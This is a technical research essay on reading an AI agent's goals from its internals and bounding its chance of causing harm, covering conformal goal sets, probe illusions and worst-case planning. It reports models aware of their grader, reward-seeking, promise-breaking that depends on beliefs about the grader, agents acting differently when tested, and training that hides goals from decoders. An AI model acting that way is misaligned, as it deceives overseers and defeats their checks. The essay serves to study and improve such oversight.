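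The internal evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of other models. An activation monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) classify these findings as evidence of awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking. The steering result comes closer to showing that a representation of the grader helps drive behaviour, but it doesn't show the model's ultimate goal.

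The goal "whatever the grader wants" is easy to add to a goal set but much harder to forecast from. The late version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what it had read about the grader. A planner would therefore need a set of possible beliefs as well as a set of goals, and would have to take the worst case over both. If the model might believe anything about its grader, this goal permits almost any behaviour.

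There may also be several such entries. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on models that care about reward itself misses similar motivations that are at least as plausible. Højmark and colleagues' method could test for some of these, but someone would first have to name them and write documents that set them against each other.

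## Whether a decoded set can be shown to contain the goal

An incomplete list of goals could still support worst-case reasoning if somebody knew how often it contained the right one. To measure that, researchers need cases in which they know the agent's true goal. In most of the studies so far they didn't know it, so they used something observable instead:

| Agent | What stood in for the goal |
|---|---|
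| Cheese maze | Whether the agent reached the cheese |
| Heist | The next object in the game's fixed order |
| Craftax | What the agent went on to achieve, gather or craft |
| Sokoban | The moves and pushes that followed |
| Chess | The solution to the puzzle |
| Grid-world language model | The goal square in the prompt |
| Audited language models | The objective that researchers trained in |

Only the language models had goals that someone had chosen, and even those goals are imperfect labels. The grid-world model also went after useless keys. The model trained to exploit 46 reward-model biases also exploited five others, so its objective could be either the 46 habits or the single aim behind them.

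The label chosen to stand in for the goal determines what a coverage figure measures. In the forgotten chess puzzles, the solution always differs from the move Leela prefers. A set containing only the solution therefore has perfect coverage if the label is the solution, and zero coverage if the label is Leela's move.

Suppose a stand-in label matches the agent's real goal in 90% of cases, and the decoded set contains that label in 95%. The set must then contain the real goal in at least 85% of cases, because the 10% where the label is wrong and the 5% where the set misses it can total at most 15%. But nobody can measure the 90% figure without knowing the real goal. In CoinRun's training levels, the label "coin" would have seemed correct for every run, although the agent was probably just moving right.

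### Turning a probe into a set

Suppose researchers do know the true goal in some episodes. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a predictor's scores into a set with a chosen coverage, is then the natural way to build a goal set from a probe. With a target of 95%, it works like this:

1. Fit the probe on one group of episodes, and keep 99 others for calibration.
2. For each calibration episode, calculate s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the true goal. A high score means the probe did badly.
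3. Sort the 99 scores and find the 95th-smallest.
4. In a new episode, score every candidate goal in the same way and keep each one that scores no higher than that.

If the 95th-smallest score is 0.97, the set contains every goal that the probe assigns a probability of at least 3%. If the probe assigns 80% to the cheese, 15% to the corner, 4% to a dead end and 1% to another square, the set contains the first three.

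The method works because the true goal's score in the new episode is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. The set misses the goal only if that rank is 96th or worse, which happens at most 5% of the time. For n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The top-k sets for the grid-world model had a fixed size, but how often they contained the goal was unknown. A conformal set is built to contain the goal at a chosen rate, here 95%, and its size depends on the probe. Even a useless probe reaches that rate, but it has to keep nearly every candidate to do so.

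The ranks are equally likely only if the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that they would be just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but video frames from a handful of episodes aren't, because they resemble one another more than they resemble frames from a new episode.

The 95% is also an average over new episodes and over the batches of calibration cases that researchers might have drawn. With any particular batch of 99, the long-run coverage usually lies between about 90% and 98%. The misses can all fall in the same kind of situation. If the maze agent settled in a dead end in one maze out of twenty, a set that never included dead ends could still meet the target, and someone relying on it could wrongly conclude that a vase in a dead end was safe.

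### When the cheese moves

Suppose researchers calibrate the probe in mazes like those used in training, with the cheese equally likely to be in any of 25 squares. They then run the agent in larger mazes, where the cheese could be in any of 625 squares, including the original 25.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Here that event is the cheese lying outside the original 25 squares, which has a probability of 0 in calibration and 600/625 in use, so the distance is 0.96. Coverage can fall from 0.95 by as much as this distance, which leaves no guaranteed coverage in use.

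A calculation specific to this example gives a slightly higher minimum coverage of 3.8%, because the cheese still lands in the original squares 4% of the time and the set covers 95% of those cases on average.

The set may contain the goal much more often than its guarantee requires. Channel 55 tracks the cheese's position in the maze, so a probe that relied on it might keep working when the cheese is moved. But calibration with the cheese in its original squares gives no evidence of this. If the agent nearly always reaches the cheese in the calibration mazes, a set containing only "cheese" looks safe. In the test mazes of Mini and colleagues, however, where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent reached it only about 71.4% of the time. If the label is where the agent ended up, the set's coverage would drop to that figure.

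### Reweighting the calibration cases

Weighted conformal prediction tries to correct for such a change. Each calibration case gets the weight w = q/p, where q is how often that kind of situation occurs in use and p is how often it occurs in calibration. The new case gets a weight too, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score such that the calibration cases scoring at or below it hold at least 95% of the total weight.

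In the example with 25 squares, p is zero for the other 600 squares, so there is nothing to reweight. When the cheese appears in one of those 600, the method has to keep every candidate.

Suppose instead that 10% of calibration mazes have the cheese outside the original squares, compared with 96% in use. An outside case then has a weight of 0.96/0.10 = 9.6, and an inside case has a weight of 0.04/0.90, or about 0.04. A batch of 99 calibration mazes contains about ten outside cases. If the new case is also outside, it has about 9% of the total weight, more than the 5% that the method can leave out, so the set still has to contain every possible goal. The method would need roughly 190 calibration mazes before it could exclude any goal.

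The researchers also have to know q and p, and the same kind of situation has to lead to the same goals in use as in calibration. Weighting by the cheese's position won't help if the agent's aim depends on something nobody recorded. The extreme case is an agent that can tell a test from real use and has a different aim in each, because no weighting of test episodes would reveal its aim in real use.

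### One network with one goal

The calculations so far treat each episode as having its own goal. If an agent pursues the same goal in every episode, as the CoinRun agent apparently did, 99 episodes test the method on only one goal, and researchers can't use them to estimate how often it would find a different goal. For that, they would need to calibrate the method on other networks whose goals they know.

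AuditBench's 56 language models are the closest thing to such a collection, but they share 14 planted behaviours. For a model with a new goal, each behaviour counts as roughly one case, and a 95% target needs at least 19 cases. With only 14, the formula requires the 15th-smallest score, which does not exist, so the method would have to keep every candidate.

Planting more behaviours would solve that problem but not the problem of exchangeability. Researchers choose these behaviours and train them in, so a goal that emerges by accident in ordinary training does not come from the same source.

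### Probes that learn the answer themselves

Conformal prediction works however a probe gets its answers, even if the probe computes them itself, as long as new cases resemble the calibration cases. Trusting a decoded set on cases that differ from these requires some reason to think that the probe reads something the network contains and uses.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test of how much of the work a probe does itself. They studied probes that read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

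| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could have memorized nearly any labelling, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

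By the same reasoning, the 99.3% accuracy in Heist is weak evidence, because the probe only needed to know which objects were left. If someone permuted the four labels at random, a linear probe could learn them equally well, so its selectivity would be zero.

A more useful control would keep the visible situation fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does something like this with probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by learning only each activation's position. One control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. In Heist, one could label runs in the unlocked maze by the object the agent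 went to, then shuffle those labels among runs with the same objects remaining. A probe that beat this control would be detecting something about the agent's choice.

Control tasks can mislead as well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts a language model for the label. On control tasks, it was the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since the network's activations might also contribute.

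### A decoder that fits any algorithm

A selective probe may still decode information that the network never uses, so researchers also test decoders by intervening on the network's activations. In a framework called causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm with an internal variable, such as the location of a target. They then search for an invertible function φ that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, one of which should correspond to the variable. To test this correspondence, they copy that coordinate from one run into another, convert the result back into activations, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

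In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this test is nearly worthless if φ can be any invertible function. Under fairly mild conditions, for any network and any algorithm, some φ makes the two match perfectly. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every output is reachable from each layer, and that the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs. A complicated enough φ can then identify the inputs from their activations and convert the edited coordinates into whatever activations yield the desired output.

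They also found such functions in practice. In one task, a language model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. A flexible φ matched the proposed algorithm with 100% accuracy even when the language model had random weights and couldn't do the task.

An unrestricted decoder is therefore no better than watching the agent for identifying its goal. "Get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same actions in CoinRun's training levels, so a flexible φ could make the network match either one.

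Restricting φ doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many different algorithms can align with the same network, as Sutter and colleagues note. A goal set can allow for this by including the goal from every explanation that fits, but only if someone has found all of those explanations.

### Illusions with simple decoders

The usual response is to allow only linear decoders. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that non-linearly encodes a variable affecting its output, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do use such an encoding. Linear decoders also revealed more about the language model in experiments by Sutter and colleagues, because their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress in training, while the most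 flexible decoders scored nearly 100% throughout.

But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how patching a single direction can create an illusion. Suppose a layer of a maze agent has two coordinates. The first is +1 when the cheese is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, but no later layer uses this coordinate. The second makes the agent turn right when it is positive, but it is always 0 in ordinary runs. The activations are (1, 0) with the cheese on the right and (−1, 0) with it on the left.

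Suppose an experimenter now patches the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from the first run into the second. The activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the agent turns right. The experimenter would conclude that the agent uses the diagonal direction to locate the cheese, although in ordinary runs neither coordinate links the cheese to the agent's turns.

Wu and colleagues replied that a network's real variables may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions doesn't make an explanation false. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, answer with examples in which the link between the decoded variable and the output is itself implausible. They trained a linear decoder on sentences where a masculine subject was supposed to take "is" and a feminine one "are". English has no such rule, and the language model they used handles singular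 and plural verbs competently. Yet copying the decoded "gender" from one sentence to another changed the verb as the invented rule predicted. The decoder had combined a direction that separates the subjects by gender with an unrelated one that controls the verb.

A second example is less obviously absurd. When a person adds 27 and 64, the units add up to more than 9, so a one carries to the tens. *Parasite Features* describes a decoder for this carry in Llama 3.1 8B, and editing the decoded carry changed the answer by ten, as expected. But removing the two dimensions the decoder had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Backup components might have compensated, but the model apparently hardly needed those dimensions to add.

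### Stricter tests

Removing what a decoder has found can expose such illusions, and so can mapping what the network does across the whole decoded plane. In the example of a genuine feature in *Parasite Features*, ordinary inputs lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. In the examples of false features, ordinary inputs lay together in a region where edits had no effect, and the output changed only further out. Most of the successful single-location edits in Heist used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so a similar map would be worth making for Heist.

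A decoder should also work on cases unlike those it was fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible decoder on sentences with entirely new names, its accuracy fell sharply. For the maze agent, one could fit a decoder with the cheese in the left half of the maze and test it with the cheese in the right half.

These tests help keep false goals out of the set, but for worst-case reasoning it matters more that the set includes the real one. A linear decoder will miss a goal that the network encodes in some other way, and each further test adds to the risk of rejecting the real goal. A flexible decoder rarely misses the real goal, but it can't rule out false ones.

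Researchers can measure both kinds of error by planting goals in networks, because they then know what the decoder should find. The results apply to networks with planted goals, and extending them to other networks raises the problem of exchangeability again. Training a network against a decoder can also make the decoder unreliable, since the training may make a goal undetectable to the decoder without removing it.

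### If single neurons are readable

Much of the difficulty comes from having to search for directions. Researchers search for them because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. As Sharkey and colleagues put it in 2025, networks do not naturally decompose into neurons. Several groups challenged this view in late 2026.

In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, its positive activations and its negative ones. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

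In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron has triggers that look unrelated, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but it adds "John" for both.

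*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model's specialized sub-networks at each step raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the test on 23 models. In four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per word or word fragment as the smallest, so tracing a single decision may still get harder as models grow.

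Other researchers are more sceptical about Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

If the findings hold up, they would give researchers a principled reason to restrict the decoder. The proof about arbitrary algorithms and the parasite features both depend on the freedom to choose new coordinates, which researchers give up when they read neurons as they are. Reading neurons could also help researchers find goals that nobody had thought to label. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in language models. The method compared each neuron with its counterpart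 from before the behaviour was trained in, so it requires the earlier version of the model.

Ruling goals out would remain difficult. In a model with a million neurons, the 2–4% of poles with no explanation would number 40,000 to 80,000. A goal might also be spread across many neurons that are individually easy to read, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts. Most of this evidence comes from language and image models, not from agents that play games. The Sokoban agent's named channels suggest that game-playing agents can be similarly readable, but a channel with a clear label need not reveal the agent's goal. The maze agent's channel 55 tracks the cheese whether or not the agent goes after it.

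## From a set of goals to a limit on behaviour

A set that certainly contains the agent's goal limits the agent's behaviour only if someone can also predict how the agent would pursue each goal in the set. With those predictions, a short calculation gives a maximum chance of harm. The version below combines standard results to illustrate this, and is not a published theorem about decoded goals.

### The bound and its proof

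Give each goal g in the set 𝒢 a predicted policy π_g, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions in every state. Let q(g) be the chance that an agent following π_g would do some particular harm, such as breaking a vase, within H steps. The real agent follows its own policy π. Suppose that, except with probability δ, some goal g in the set satisfies

TV(π(· | s), π_g(· | s)) ≤ ε

in every state s that the agent can reach, and that the same g works in all of them. TV is the total variation distance, here between two sets of action probabilities. If π_g goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the agent goes left 69% and right 31%, the distance is 0.01. Then

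P(harm) ≤ (largest q(g) in 𝒢) + Hε + δ

To prove this, we can compare the real agent with a second agent that follows π_g, giving both the same starting state and the same random numbers. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses this technique, called coupling, to compare a policy with an updated version of itself. If two policies are within ε of each other in some state, we can arrange the random numbers so that both agents choose the same action there with probability at least 1 − ε. The agents stay in the same state until they first choose different actions, because the environment uses the same random numbers for both.

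Each step therefore adds at most ε to the chance that the two agents have diverged, so that chance is at most Hε over the whole run. If they never diverge, either both break the vase or neither does. The real agent's chance of breaking it is therefore at most q(g) + Hε. Since the right g is unknown, the planner uses the largest q(g) in the set. With probability up to δ, no goal in the set fits, and the agent might then be certain to break the vase, so this case adds at most δ to the bound.

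With H = 50, the bound depends heavily on ε:

| ε | Largest q(g) | Hε | δ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 | Above 1, so no limit |

The proof in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* gives a slightly tighter middle term, 1 − (1 − ε)^H. This lowers the second bound to about 0.67, which is still too high to be reassuring.

A better proof would not remove the growth with H, because an agent might follow π_g except for an ε chance, at every step, of smashing the vase. It would then smash the vase with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^H, even if π_g never goes near it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves a similar result for learning to copy an expert. One mistake can cause the copy to lose reward at every later step, so its total loss can grow with the square of H. Without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids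 this, even if the learner can ask the expert for advice while learning.

### What has to be true

The predicted policies have to reflect how competent the agent is. If both are trying to reach the goal square, an agent with a perfect map should take a different route from GPT-OSS-20B, whose decoded map was blurred. A forecaster who overestimates the agent's skill will miss accidents, and one who underestimates it may trust a barrier that the agent can get around. The agent may also fail to act on what it has worked out, as when Leela's network finds a winning move and then discards it.

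Mistakes raise the bound much less if the forecaster has predicted them. Take an agent that turns the wrong way 10% of the time. If π_g always turns the right way, ε is at least 0.1, and the bound counts every wrong turn as if it broke the vase. If π_g includes the same wrong turns in the same proportions, ε can be close to zero, and the wrong turns raise q(g) only to the extent that they lead to the vase.

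For most agents, nobody has measured ε. Arghal and colleagues come closest: they found that 82.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's moves were best on the decoded map. A policy that always makes a best move on that map would therefore differ from the model on at least 17.5% of moves. If the two had a 17.5% chance of disagreeing at every step, there would be an 85% chance that they disagreed at least once within ten steps.

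Errors also accumulated when a decoder predicted the model's plan directly from activations recorded before the model reasoned. The decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. If each move had an independent 41.5% chance of being right, all five would be right only 1.2% of the time, so the errors are concentrated in some episodes. This is mildly encouraging, but a worst-case bound can't rely on it.

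The condition on ε is a little stricter than it needs to be. The proof also works if the distance averages at most ε over the states the agent visits at each step, so a measured average could be enough. But the average has to be measured under the conditions in which the agent will run.

Calculating q(g) also requires a model of the environment. If the model's next-state probabilities are off by up to η in total variation, the bound increases by Hη, by the same proof. Over 50 steps, an η of 0.001 adds 0.05, as much as the agent's unexplained behaviour adds in the better of the two examples. η is zero in a game whose code is available.

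Finally, δ covers both the case where the set lacks the right goal and the case where it contains the right goal with a bad prediction attached. If δ comes from a conformal set, the resulting bound holds on average over episodes, as the set's coverage does.

### When the goal changes on the way

The proof relies on the agent keeping one goal throughout. But the Heist agent changes target whenever it collects an object, and the maze agent can turn back from the corner towards the cheese.

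Suppose the agent may act on any goal in the set at each step. Two goals over 20 steps give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, but a forecaster doesn't have to check them one by one. Dynamic programming works backward from the end instead, taking the worst goal at each step. Let W_t(s) be the worst chance of harm for an agent in state s at step t. It is 1 if the harm has happened and 0 if the run has ended without it. Otherwise,

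W_t(s) = max over g of Σₐ π_g(a | s) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · W_{t+1}(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. With 100 states, two goals and 20 steps, this means evaluating the expression after "max" 4,000 times. The result also covers agents that change goals in response to what happens, which a sequence fixed in advance does not. In the bound, W₀ for the starting state replaces the largest q(g).

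A corridor example shows what a forecast with fixed goals can miss. The corridor's squares are numbered from 0 to 10. One goal is to reach the left end and the other is to reach the right end. The agent starts on square 5, moves one square per step, and stops permanently at whichever end it reaches. At step 20, a heavy shutter comes down on square 5.

With either goal, the agent has been at one end since step 5, so the forecast gives no chance of an accident. If the goal changes at every step, the agent alternates between squares 5 and 4 and is under the shutter at step 20. The backward calculation finds this case because the only dangerous square at step 20 is 5, so the dangerous squares at step 19 are 4 and 6, those at step 18 are 3, 5 and 7, and by step 0 they include the starting square. Unlike the mixed goals in the earlier corridor, neither goal here gives the agent any reason to be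 in the middle.

Arghal and colleagues saw outwardly similar behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B, which sometimes got stuck moving back and forth. They therefore ended each run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest route. Nobody has shown that the model's goal was changing, and the model may have been lost.

Allowing a new goal at every step can also be far too pessimistic. When Rigter and colleagues planned for a list of possible environments, they found that an adversary that could switch environments at every step had "too much power". They let it switch only every n steps, and larger values of n gave better policies but took more computation. They had also claimed that the step-by-step version finds the exact minimax-regret policy when the uncertainties in different states are independent. Rigter (2022) acknowledges in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*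 that this claim was wrong. The calculation of W does not depend on it, because W concerns a chance of harm, not regret.

A forecaster could limit how many times the agent changes goal by including its current goal and the number of changes left in the state. In the corridor, an agent that changes goal at most twice cannot be on square 5 at step 20, because it will have reached an end by then. With three changes it can be there, by going four squares left, seven right, six left and three right. Evidence that the agent seldom changes goal could therefore rule out the accident, even if the forecaster doesn't know which goal the agent has.

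The switching version also has the advantage of requiring less of the goal set. In each state, the agent's action probabilities must be close to those of some goal on the list, or to a mixture of them, but the goal can differ from state to state. An agent whose true goal is missing from the list may still meet this condition. The step-by-step worst case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used has a similar advantage.

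### What watching the agent can rule out

Decoding goals is worthwhile only if it rules out actions that an observer could not rule out by watching the agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates which actions an observer who has watched an agent in training can rule out after the environment changes, under generous assumptions. The agent has a model of its world, correctly believes what its actions do in the training environment, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. The observer has unlimited data from training, including the utility.

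The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. Among those patients, A works half the time and B always works. The AI then chooses treatments for patients who all take a second drug that puts their blood pressure at that level.

The training data show what to expect for the 40% who would have been at that level anyway. For the other 60%, the AI could believe anything. If it expects A to cure all of them and B none, it will estimate success rates of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. If it expects the reverse, the estimates will be 0.2 for A and 1 for B. B's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

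Bellot and colleagues prove that data from additional environments can narrow these ranges. They also prove that if the AI learns only that part of its environment has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any action, no matter what data the AI was trained on.

The AI might also be pursuing a hidden proxy for the utility that the observer sees. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, B's advantage could again be anything. If the observer knows that at least 90% of the successes also count as successes under the proxy, B's advantage lies between −0.64 and 0.82.

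If a decoder identified the AI's goal as the observed utility, the range would return to −0.4 to 0.8. Decoded goals could therefore tighten these bounds, but in this example the observer still couldn't predict the treatment, because what the AI believes about the 60% would remain uncertain. To predict that the AI will choose B, the observer would have to show that it expects A's success rate among those patients to exceed B's by less than a third. A correct goal set doesn't include that belief, so a decoder would have to read it separately, even though it concerns a situation that never came up in training.

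*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) found a similar gap between goals and beliefs when it tried to infer the values of language-model agents from their actions, using 36 behavioural profiles. It identified the agents' motivations with 98–100% accuracy, but their belief systems, meaning how they interpret their objectives, with at most 34%. The higher figure applies to motivations from a fixed list. In CoinRun's training levels, even two goals could not be told apart from behaviour.

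It may be possible to recover some beliefs without decoding anything. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that can pursue many multi-step goals. An algorithm can work out the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals made of n sub-goals. But the algorithm only works if the agent can be given new goals, and the maze agent has no input for one. The theorem also leaves open whether the network contains a model of the environment that anyone could read. *Math for AI safety* lists interventions on activations among the harder cases still to be worked out.

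### The objection from over-caution

A set of goals wide enough to be safe may produce a limit that forbids everything. One destructive goal in the set raises the largest q(g) to 1, and the planner then learns nothing from the other goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) describes the same problem in certifying what agents know about their environment. If the guarantee depends on the agent's worst failure rate over all possible goals, a few very hard goals are enough to make it uninformative.

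Part of the answer is that a planner may leave a goal out and pay for it through δ. Suppose there are three goals, and ignore ε:

| Goal | Probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

With all three goals in the set, the bound is 1. Without goal 3, it is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. Leaving out goal 2 as well gives a worse bound of 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11.

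This works only if the planner can trust the 0.03. A planner who trusted all three probabilities could average the chances of harm, which gives about 0.04, and wouldn't need a worst case. The bound is therefore most useful to a planner who can show that the omitted goals are jointly unlikely but can't divide the remaining probability among the listed goals.

The planner can also try to shrink the set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected further questions to the designer to be the main remedy for a robot that avoids pots of gold as well as lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with a planner that can use the worst plausible reward in each state. The answers from a batch of environments update the probabilities before the agent acts. For a trained network, the equivalent of a question could be a test in a maze where two candidate goals lead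 to different branches.

Another remedy is to compare the worst case with something familiar. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) trains a policy against the worst reward function in a region around a learned one. Its objective includes reference responses, which keep the training from becoming too pessimistic by pulling the policy towards similar answers. A planner with a decoded goal set could similarly check whether a new arrangement of barriers is worse than the current one under any goal in the set.

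Smaller claims also help. *World Models in Pieces* shows that good performance on a small, checkable set of goals is enough to certify part of an agent's world model, and makes no claim about the rest. If every goal on the list kept the agent in the west wing of a building, the bound for a vase in the east wing would be low, even if we could say little about the west wing.

All of these remedies suit a maze or a Sokoban board better than a language model, whose possible goals nobody can list completely.

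### The objection that goals are the wrong unit

The maze agent's tendency to move towards the corner may be the sum of many small influences, and the Craftax agent's behaviour may come from thousands of reflexes. If so, these networks don't contain the goals that a list of goals would describe.

The bound still holds despite this objection, because the proof uses only the predicted policies. An entry could be "go up and right until blocked" as easily as "reach the corner", and a cautious forecaster would include both. The switching version also covers an agent that follows one entry in some states and the other elsewhere. It would not cover an agent that stands still because two opposite pushes cancel out, since neither push alone would make it stand still.

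But giving up goals makes it harder to predict behaviour in states that nobody has tested. A goal allows such predictions because one can work out how a competent agent would reach it, whereas a habit allows them only where its trigger is clear. If the list has to become as detailed as the network to be accurate, running a copy of the network would be simpler where that is possible, as in Sokoban.

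*High-level interpretability*, a research agenda for detecting AI systems' objectives, defines an objective broadly, as the criterion that an agent's internal mechanism uses to select actions. This covers both explicit search and simple rules, such as a thermostat's comparison with a set temperature. In its experiments on the maze networks, probes located the cheese more accurately in the middle and later layers of a network trained to find cheese than in those of a network trained to go to the top right. A red gem irrelevant to the task was about as hard to locate as it was in a network with random weights.

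These results fit the definition, but the researchers had no way to find the mechanism that selects actions. So they couldn't separate the criterion from the mechanism's other inputs, including the position of the mouse. A forecaster would need that distinction to turn a decoded objective into a predicted policy.

### The nearest published methods

No published method appears to calculate a worst case over goals decoded from a network. *High-level interpretability* proposes giving decoded objectives to an overseer, who could then intervene or use them in training. Cohen and Hutter instead take a worst case over models of the world, Abdel Sadek and colleagues take one over training levels, and the method with reference responses takes one over reward functions near a learned one.

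The closest work is *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which presents a guardrail for AI agents. The paper treats the agent as having an internal state that summarizes its experience, from which a decoder estimates the state of the world. The guardrail is meant to keep the agent within a "safe set", the largest collection of internal states from which some course of action still avoids failure.

*From Refusal to Recovery* also considers a decoder that returns several possible world states instead of one. The agent would then be safe only if none of those states were a failure, which leads to a minimax problem that control theorists have studied. For simplicity, the paper uses a single estimate.

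Extending this to goals would mean decoding pairs of possible world states and goals, then finding an intervention that is safe for every pair. The backward calculation of W could check a proposed intervention, but this would require predicting the agent's policy for each goal, including how it would respond to being interrupted.
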